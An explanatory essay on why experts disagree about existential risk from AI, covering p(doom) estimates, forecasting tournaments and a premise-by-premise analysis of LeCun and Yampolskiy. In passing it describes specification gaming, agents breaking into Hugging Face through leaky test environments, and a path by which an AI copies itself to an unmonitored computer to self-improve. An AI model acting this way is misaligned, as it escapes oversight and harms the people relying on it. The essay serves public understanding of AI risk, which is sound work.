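# Persistent disagreement over AI risk, and how to tell a reasoned position from a crank's fixation

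## The dispute over AI risk and the charge of crankery

AI risk here means the risk that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) traces the worry to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who predicted machines that would improve their own design faster and faster until events passed beyond human understanding. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, including the chief executives of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The subject reached cable news in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the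 decade, as Zeteo reported in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

Well-informed people disagree enormously about the size of the risk from AI, with estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from below one in ten thousand to nearly certain. The concerned are those who give catastrophe a high credence (the probability a person gives to a claim), and the sceptical are those who give it a low one. Years of argument have not brought the camps together, and members of each sometimes attribute the other's persistence to a defect of mind. Two questions are easily confused here: why the dispute does not end, and how to tell whether a particular person's long-held view is reasoned.

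### The claim and the case for it

The dispute over AI risk is about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone can therefore believe that AI does harm without being among the concerned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a post of 10 September, Gary Marcus (2026) grants that AI already causes harm but rejects the prediction that it will kill everyone by 2030. Authors define existential catastrophe differently. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) count permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime as existential. A disaster that struck a tenth of humanity and allowed recovery would not qualify.

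The usual case has three steps: very capable AI arrives, its goals differ from ours, and people fail to stop it.

People concerned about AI risk point to the pace of progress as a reason to think superintelligence could arrive soon. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month helped to change his view. Many expect superintelligence to come through recursive self-improvement,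 in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still. Klainerman replies that existing systems improve parts of themselves, such as their own coding software, towards objectives that people supply, and that nobody has shown those parts sustaining one another without human direction. He compares this to biologists' ability to make many components of a cell but not to assemble a living one. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks runaway self-improvement has already begun, but a weaker one to Christiano's forecast, because something that nobody has yet shown may still happen within a year.

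The argument about goals starts with training, where developers reward measured success and the measure can miss what they wanted. Grey and Segerie call one result specification gaming, in which the system satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. They also recount an accident at OpenAI, where someone flipped the sign of a reward while training the early language model GPT-2. The researchers slept through the run and woke to a fluent model that produced the most offensive text it could. A capable system with the wrong goal could cause harm without hating anyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that an AI indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing something else.

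Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks AI risk is an engineering problem. He said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what their instructions asked and that the test environments leaked. People who worry about AI risk could accept that description, because they fear systems that follow their instructions even when that defeats their makers' aims. The disagreement is therefore over whether better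 engineering will keep up as the systems grow more capable.

Grey and Segerie say people might fail to stop such a system because of a race in which a company that cuts safety testing ships sooner and its competitors match it or fall behind. Christiano also sees a risk of theft. He told Patel that security at the leading companies is so poor that a company that held its system back could lose it to someone less careful. LeCun replies that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no AI will suddenly appear and rule, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, blames the Hugging Face break-in largely on bad engineering in his interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen to see how bad they could get. LeCun and Jordan both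 assume that the companies could adopt this discipline, but Jordan's own account of how those companies behave gives little reason to think they will.

The claim depends on all three steps, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives arrival a 50% chance, wrong goals 50% if it arrives, and failure to stop it 40% if both have happened puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Someone who gives each step 10% puts it at 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, though neither person holds an extravagant view about any one step.

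### The range of credences

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, on 9 November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military (wording from Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover that left everyone alive would still count, so his estimates are not estimates of extinction.

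LeCun's standing in the field is at least equal to Christiano's. In Forlini's article of 1 October 2026, he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he gives no number. Others have given numbers, often called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The table draws on the round-up by Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a column by the economist Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and works already named.

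| Person | Date of statement | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | missing | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | none | Scribner |
| Paul Christiano | 9 November 2026 | about even, if development runs at full speed | AI takeover | 3 years | Wells |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | Patel |
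| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | missing | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | "doom", undefined | none | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Harford |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | missing | at least 10% | human extinction | none | The Jerusalem Post |
| Yann LeCun | missing (2025 or earlier) | under 0.01% | "doom", undefined | none | Grey and Segerie |
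| Marc Andreessen, investor | missing (2025 or earlier) | 0% | "doom", undefined | none | Grey and Segerie |

Nobody can check a forecast without a defined event and a deadline, a lesson Harford takes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting. Most of these entries lack one or the other. These gaps can hide differences between reported figures, as in Hinton's case. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) attaches his 10–20% to extinction within three decades. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. Their figure appears in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The word "independent" suggests that the lower figure allows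 for his colleagues' views. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

Lists like this one also favour people with striking views, which a survey can partly correct. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey. It asked for the probability, with no deadline, that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The wide spread is therefore not due to a few outspoken people, though these answers predate everything that alarmed Christiano in 2026. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. He warns that the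 models are probably repeating published human estimates, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

### Six terms for weighing a dispute

An example from outside AI makes the vocabulary easier. Suppose two people disagree about whether a bridge is unsafe.

One of them would take either side of a bet at four to one against the bridge being unsafe, so that person's credence that it is unsafe is 20%. A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. If 2 in every 100 bridges of this age and design prove unsafe, the base rate is 2%, which is a sensible starting estimate before anyone inspects this one.

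Then an inspector finds a crack. A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If 80% of unsafe bridges have such a crack and 10% of safe ones do, the ratio is 8. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so 2 to 98 becomes 16 to 98, a credence of about 14%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would not change the credence.

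A crux is a question whose answer would change how confident a person is in the disputed claim. If both people would change their minds depending on whether the crack reaches the main girder, that question is a crux for both, and they can stop arguing and measure the crack.

Kauk, citing a forecasting tournament, notes that domain experts and superforecasters differ roughly tenfold in their estimates of existential risk from AI. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, while superforecasters are chosen for their proven accuracy on short-range forecasting questions, whatever the subject. A superforecaster may be a retired accountant who has beaten most rivals on hundreds of questions about elections and oil prices.

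This method is hard to apply to AI risk because there is no obvious class of similar cases from which to take a base rate. Someone who starts from past scares about new technology will begin with a probability near zero, and someone who starts from what happened when a stronger group met a weaker one will begin much higher. The likelihood ratios are no easier to estimate. Christiano said in Toronto that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad, which amounts to claiming a ratio well above 1. LeCun attributes the Hugging Face break-in, from the same period, to leaky test environments. Those would produce break-ins whether or not AI threatens humanity, so for him the ratio is close to 1. Two people can therefore apply the method correctly to the same events and disagree more than they did before.

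### The charge of crankery

A crank is someone who protects a view from evidence and criticism, and a view held that way is a fixation. A reasoned position is a view whose holder lets evidence and criticism change it.

LeCun made the charge against people worried about AI risk on 1 October 2026. He told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded" and that the followers of effective altruism who work in AI companies suffer from "paranoia". Effective altruism is a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. LeCun based this partly on Amodei's connections, since Amodei's sister is married to a founder of philanthropies close to the movement. Those connections might help explain how Amodei came to his opinion, but they are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. LeCun has separate and better arguments on that question.

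Those who warn of AI risk make a similar charge against the sceptics, in milder terms. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to their 2025 book that some eminent scientists "wave the concerns aside without articulating much in the way of counterargument". They accuse the sceptics of declining to engage, which is central to any accusation of crankery, though they call nobody mad. Whether or not the description was fair when they wrote it, it does not fit the sceptics of October 2026. Klainerman answered the argument about self-improvement at length, and LeCun replied briefly on capability, goals and control.

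### Being right and being reasonable

Events could show who was right about AI risk without showing who was a crank. A man might have decided thirty years ago that machines would destroy humanity, never read an objection to the end, and treated every piece of news as confirmation. If the catastrophe came, he would be right but still fixated. A woman might have followed the research, named in advance the results that would worry her, and raised her estimate of the risk from 1% to 4% when some of them appeared. If the catastrophe came, she would have leaned the wrong way, but she may have been as reasonable as anyone could be on the evidence. Similarly, if no catastrophe came, a sceptic who never looked at the evidence could have been right by luck, and a careful pessimist could have been wrong.

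A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right, since events given a 4% chance should still happen about once in twenty-five times. There are enough bridges and elections to compare a person's forecasts with what happened, but human extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to make the comparison. Harford notes that Tetlock's method, "set a deadline and wait", is not wholly satisfactory here. Anyone judging a long-held conviction about AI risk before the outcome is known has to look at how its holder treats evidence, which first requires knowing which evidence would bear on the disagreement.

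## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

Evidence can settle a disagreement only if both people are answering the same question, so the first step is to specify the event, the date and what the probability means. The second step is to write out each side's argument as a chain of premises and sort the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. The aim is to find the root differences, which are the ones that would resolve the others if they were resolved.

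### Fixing the event and the date

As Grey and Segerie note, there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so a reader has to check which event each number refers to. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy, so the 10% is not a forecast of extinction. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between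 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The tournaments also drew on different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

An estimate of the risk also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about it. When Saeri and colleagues told the experts to assume cost-effective precautions, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Someone who expects governments to act and someone who expects them to do nothing could therefore give very different estimates even if they agree about the technology.

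Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% is among the highest published estimates. When Lex Fridman asked him how probable it was that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation, he replied, "What's the timeframe?", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Fridman chose a hundred years. A person could accept both Christiano's 10% for the coming year and Yampolskiy's near certainty for the coming century without contradiction.

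### Chance and ignorance

Two people who have agreed on the event and the date can still mean different things by a percentage. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a die. Suppose someone has seen only three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. If they are asked how likely a star is on the next roll, 1/3 is a sensible answer, because a third of the visible faces have one. If they are asked how sure they can be of a star from what is known, the answer is 1/6, because only one face in six certainly has one. If they are asked how possible a star is, the answer is 4/6, because four faces might have one. Three people with identical knowledge could thus report 33%, 17% and 67%.

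Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", which is the strength of the evidence for a claim. He calls the 4/6 "Plausibility", which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim from one. The gap between them is ignorance. He represents a person's position with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the formula gives 1/3, as it should.

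People can arrive at the same probability from very different positions. Someone with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. So does someone with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who knows almost nothing either way. The two should react differently to news. If a new finding moves 0.001 from ignorance to C, the ignorant person's probability rises from 25% to 40%. The well-informed person has no ignorance to draw on, so the 0.001 has to come from N, and the probability rises only to 25.1%. A large swing after one piece of news may therefore be reasonable in one person and odd in another who started from the same number.

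Different probabilities can also hide agreement. In one study, a concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have had the same Belief, 0.0005, if N was 0.0015 for the concerned group and 0.4995 for the sceptics. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. He does not claim that this happened, and the groups' reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions that would have shown whether they did.

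Pooling opinions makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose two experts with independent evidence say 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, each expert has some reason to expect catastrophe and none to rule it out, and their combined Belief rises to 32%. If the experts are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, a standard combination rule gives about 4%.

Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He concedes that the rules for combining the answers can give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable. Even someone who distrusts the arithmetic can use the answers to tell whether a high probability comes from evidence of danger or from a lack of evidence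 of safety.

### Sorting the premises

A total can also hide which step of the argument is in dispute. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into four component probabilities, but uses illustrative values for them because, as far as its authors knew, nobody had asked experts for estimates. Many different sets of components produce the same total, so the published totals cannot show where two people disagree. Writing out both people's arguments can show which step they dispute.

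The earlier dispute about a bridge includes an example of each kind of premise. "Unsafe means likely to fail within ten years" is a definition. "There is a crack in the girder" is a present fact, "traffic will double by 2035" is a forecast, and "road salt makes cracks grow" is a causal claim. "A 1% chance of collapse is too high" is a value judgement. Two engineers might argue at length about the crack before discovering that they disagree only about whether a 1% chance of collapse is too high.

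*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the arguments of a whole public debate in this way. It covers the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives, from its start in April 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them. At each step, one model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their output and made the final decision.

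They also supplied premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these. Guests stated more than 90% of their factual premises but left over 40% of their value judgements unstated, perhaps because they thought them too obvious to mention.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction on thirty summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. On an earlier version, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. But the students worked from summaries the models had written, so their check would not have caught a distortion in the summary itself.

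The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, except those by the same speaker, for 9,182 pairs in all. They then used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. The answer was no for 82% of the pairs, so the optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly do contradict each other. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI and human relationships, where people on opposite sides were often talking about different things.

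The models then identified the premises that conflicted, and counted a conflict as a root difference if it did not depend on any other conflict. The table compares how often each kind of premise appears in the paired arguments with how often it produces a root difference. If people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns of shares would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root differences | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
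|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Causal claims and forecasts account for two-thirds of the root differences. Guests talked about present facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them relatively rarely. Koçak and colleagues see one recurring question in the causal arguments, which is whether AI is a designed object whose makers can anticipate what it does, or a process whose abilities and failures they can't fully foresee. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found much the same division in a survey of AI experts.

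One objection is that value conflicts are there but go unspoken. Koçak and colleagues answer that their models recovered unspoken values, and that the same method found plenty of value conflict over AI and relationships, where value judgements made up about 30% of the root differences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had concerned and sceptical people argue for months, also traced the gap to differences in worldview more than in morals. This evidence answers the objection fairly well, but only for arguments about how large the risk is. People who agree on that can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and a sample of arguments about the size of the risk would contain little of that dispute.

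The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of either camp, and the study covers only the reasons they gave in public, which may not be why they hold their views. The study also pairs people who spoke years apart, such as the chip designer Jim Keller in episode 70 and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in episode 475. Their forecasts may differ partly because of what was known at the time. The students did not check the later steps, either. Both working models found the same clash about 74% of the time. The ranking in the table is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

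### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

Koçak and colleagues set out one pair in full, LeCun and Yampolskiy. Fridman interviewed LeCun in March 2024 and Yampolskiy that June. LeCun was then chief AI scientist of Meta's research group and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would take a perpetual safety machine, and he compares this to building a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. He says AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet people who want to misuse them. To guarantee their safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He leaves unsaid that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Mathematical proofs that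 a program behaves correctly can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where no one is checking. Existential risks also allow no second chance. He concludes that the control problem has no lasting solution.

LeCun reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that superintelligence will not arrive in a single event, because developers will build something as smart as a cat, then something smarter, and add safeguards at each stage. Many groups will be building AI, so if one system goes rogue, the good ones can be used against it. He thinks the desire to dominate belongs to social species such as chimpanzees and humans, and that engineers have every incentive to make AI submissive instead. He compares AI to jet engines, which became safe through decades of refinement without any general theory of safety, and says a better engine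 was also a safer one. On misuse, he argues that personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative AI as a spam filter screens out junk mail, that every advance in history has produced countermeasures, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also argues that language models add little to what someone trying to make biological weapons can already look up, that such weapons require practical skill, and that even states avoid using them.

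The models found seven clashes between these arguments and classed three as root disagreements. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The second is a causal question about whether good AIs can make the failure of a bad one recoverable. The third, which they labelled factual, is whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery. The other four clashes supposedly all depend on the forecast. They concern step-by-step safeguards, built-in obedience, whether better AI is safer AI, and whether jet engines or perpetual motion is the better analogy.

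In the interviews, Yampolskiy's position does not seem to depend on whether progress is gradual. He told Fridman that developers might do a good job with the next few generations of models, and that defenders can "keep up for a while" but not indefinitely. Ten years of smooth progress would therefore confirm LeCun's forecast without changing Yampolskiy's conclusion. The two also agree that nobody can prove an AI safe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that there is no "silver bullet" or mathematical proof for designing safeguards, and that engineers will sometimes get them wrong and correct them. But he calls it ridiculous to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone.

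That remark leads to the real disagreement, which is whether the first serious failure of a very capable AI would be existential. Yampolskiy thinks it could be, because the damage a system can do grows with its abilities, while LeCun thinks other AIs of similar ability would contain it. LeCun can accept Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance, since it is true by definition. The second and third root differences both reduce to this question of whether the first failure would be existential. So does the choice of analogy, because engineers could learn from failed jet engines only while failures were survivable.

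Each man's argument also relies on a premise he does not establish. LeCun conceded to Fridman that large language models are "not controllable" and rested his case on a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI, whose built-in goals would include obeying people. His argument is therefore weaker if companies reach superintelligence with something like today's language models. Yampolskiy goes from saying that nobody can guarantee safety to saying that disaster is nearly certain, which is a much stronger claim. If the chance of a fatal failure is the same every year, it has to be about 9% a year to produce a 99.99% chance of disaster over a century. A yearly chance of 0.1% would also rule out a guarantee of safety, but it adds up to only about 10% over the same period. Evidence about the size of the yearly risk could change both men's minds, but the analogies to a perpetual motion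 machine and a jet engine don't help estimate it.

Other pairs disagree about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and contradict themselves. Yudkowsky described a specific path by which an AI might find security flaws, copy itself to a poorly monitored computer, and improve itself there. More detail about that path would not impress someone who rejects that style of argument. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five kinds of premise do not include a separate category for this sort of disagreement.

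### Empirical and normative disagreements

The Delphi study helps separate disagreements that evidence could settle from those it could not. The experts rated how severe each risk was, how vulnerable various groups were to it, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They had three rounds to clear up misunderstandings, so the disagreement that remained is less likely to come from defining terms differently.

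Saeri and colleagues judge that the disagreement over vulnerability is largely empirical, because better data could show who is exposed to which risks. They judge the disagreement over responsibility to be largely normative. Measurement can't settle whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for the harm when many AI systems interact badly, because that depends on how much blame belongs to a distant cause. This division is the researchers' own interpretation of the ratings and comments, but a plausible one.

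The experts' typical estimates of severity clustered around "substantial" harm, but they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. The dispute over AI risk is entirely about those extreme outcomes. Disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems with the wrong goals, than for risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime. The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, since some members volunteered and each rated only the risks they knew about. That would raise the estimates, but it is less obvious that it would change which questions are empirical.

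### What each kind of difference calls for

Differences of definition are the easiest to deal with, so it makes sense to start with them. Each person can restate the claim without the disputed word. Suppose one person counts a takeover that leaves everyone alive as "doom" and the other counts only extinction. Each can give a separate probability for each event, and they may find that their estimates match.

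When the two sides disagree about present facts, they need data. For example, LeCun claims that language models give little help to someone trying to make biological weapons. Researchers can test this by giving some novices a model and others only a search engine. The claim needs a date because the answer may change as models improve.

Forecasts need a date too, and after that, settling them is mostly a matter of waiting. In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, while Yampolskiy cited prediction markets that pointed to 2026. If the two could agree on what counts as human-level AI, they could settle their disagreement by waiting. People can't settle forecasts of extinction this way, but they can often test forecasts about the events leading up to it.

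When the two sides disagree about causes, they need a test for which they predict different results. LeCun and Yampolskiy could test whether AI defenders still contain AI attackers as both grow more capable, including when the attacker has a head start. LeCun should expect containment to hold, and Yampolskiy should expect it to fail at some point. They would have to say in advance what result would count. Otherwise LeCun could blame a failure on poor design, and Yampolskiy could dismiss a success by saying that the attacker was not yet clever enough.

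Differences of value remain after all of this. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One thinks no benefit could justify that risk, while the other thinks cures for major diseases would. More evidence about AI will not resolve their disagreement, but they can bargain. They might let development continue on condition that it stops if a system fails a test they have both agreed on. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements over causes and forecasts can turn into conflicts of identity and value, after which bargaining may be the only option left.

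## What happened when the two sides argued at length

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people to argue at length about threats to humanity. In 2022 it ran a large tournament that covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. In 2023 it gave 22 people eight weeks to discuss only AI risk and work out why they disagreed. Both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they began.

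### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats, who went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

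A tournament can't pay out for a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that most of the money therefore went to participants for persuading others, guessing what other participants would say, or predicting smaller events on the way to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

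In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the figures for AI, where the experts are AI specialists.

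| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were further apart on AI than on any other threat. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose only to 1%, so the dispute was not mainly about whether such AI would arrive.

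Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the result would be puzzling if participants had sifted the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions so distant that no outcome was likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

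The extreme long-range forecasts are weak support, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come late and suddenly would make the same forecasts. The overestimates are stronger support. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. But this could also be ordinary ignorance of what strangers think. Both observations concern only the worried participants, so they do little to explain why the superforecasters did not change their views.

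The exact size of the smallest estimates may not mean much. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in how many?") than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but that it had probably affected the tournament less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested whether it did. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions whose outcomes are now known, but these are short-range questions and cannot show whose estimate of extinction was better.

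### Whether the participants knew the arguments

Alexander objected that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He suspected this was true even of some AI experts, who might have spent their careers working on robot arms. He also doubted that even a smart person could absorb the subject in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

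McCluskey's account of the tournament supports this. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, so there was little persuasion. His main success was with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, they began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had other, similar doubts that the two of them never discussed.

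Other participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had faded. Another wished for calls, saying that comment threads had never produced a conversation in which both people learned something. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusual.

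These are good reasons to doubt that the tournament was a fair test of argument, but they are no reason to think a fairer test would have produced agreement. Alexander did not claim that it would, and he concluded that this was "a real, strong disagreement". In May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most kept their estimates.

### Eight weeks on one question

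The 2023 project comes close to testing Alexander's objection, although it ended before he published it. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

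The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count, although many of the concerned would call that an existential catastrophe too.

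From April to the end of May 2023 the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

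| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 167 times. Little of even that small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which reclassified the risk more than it reduced the concern. The sixth gave no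 reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

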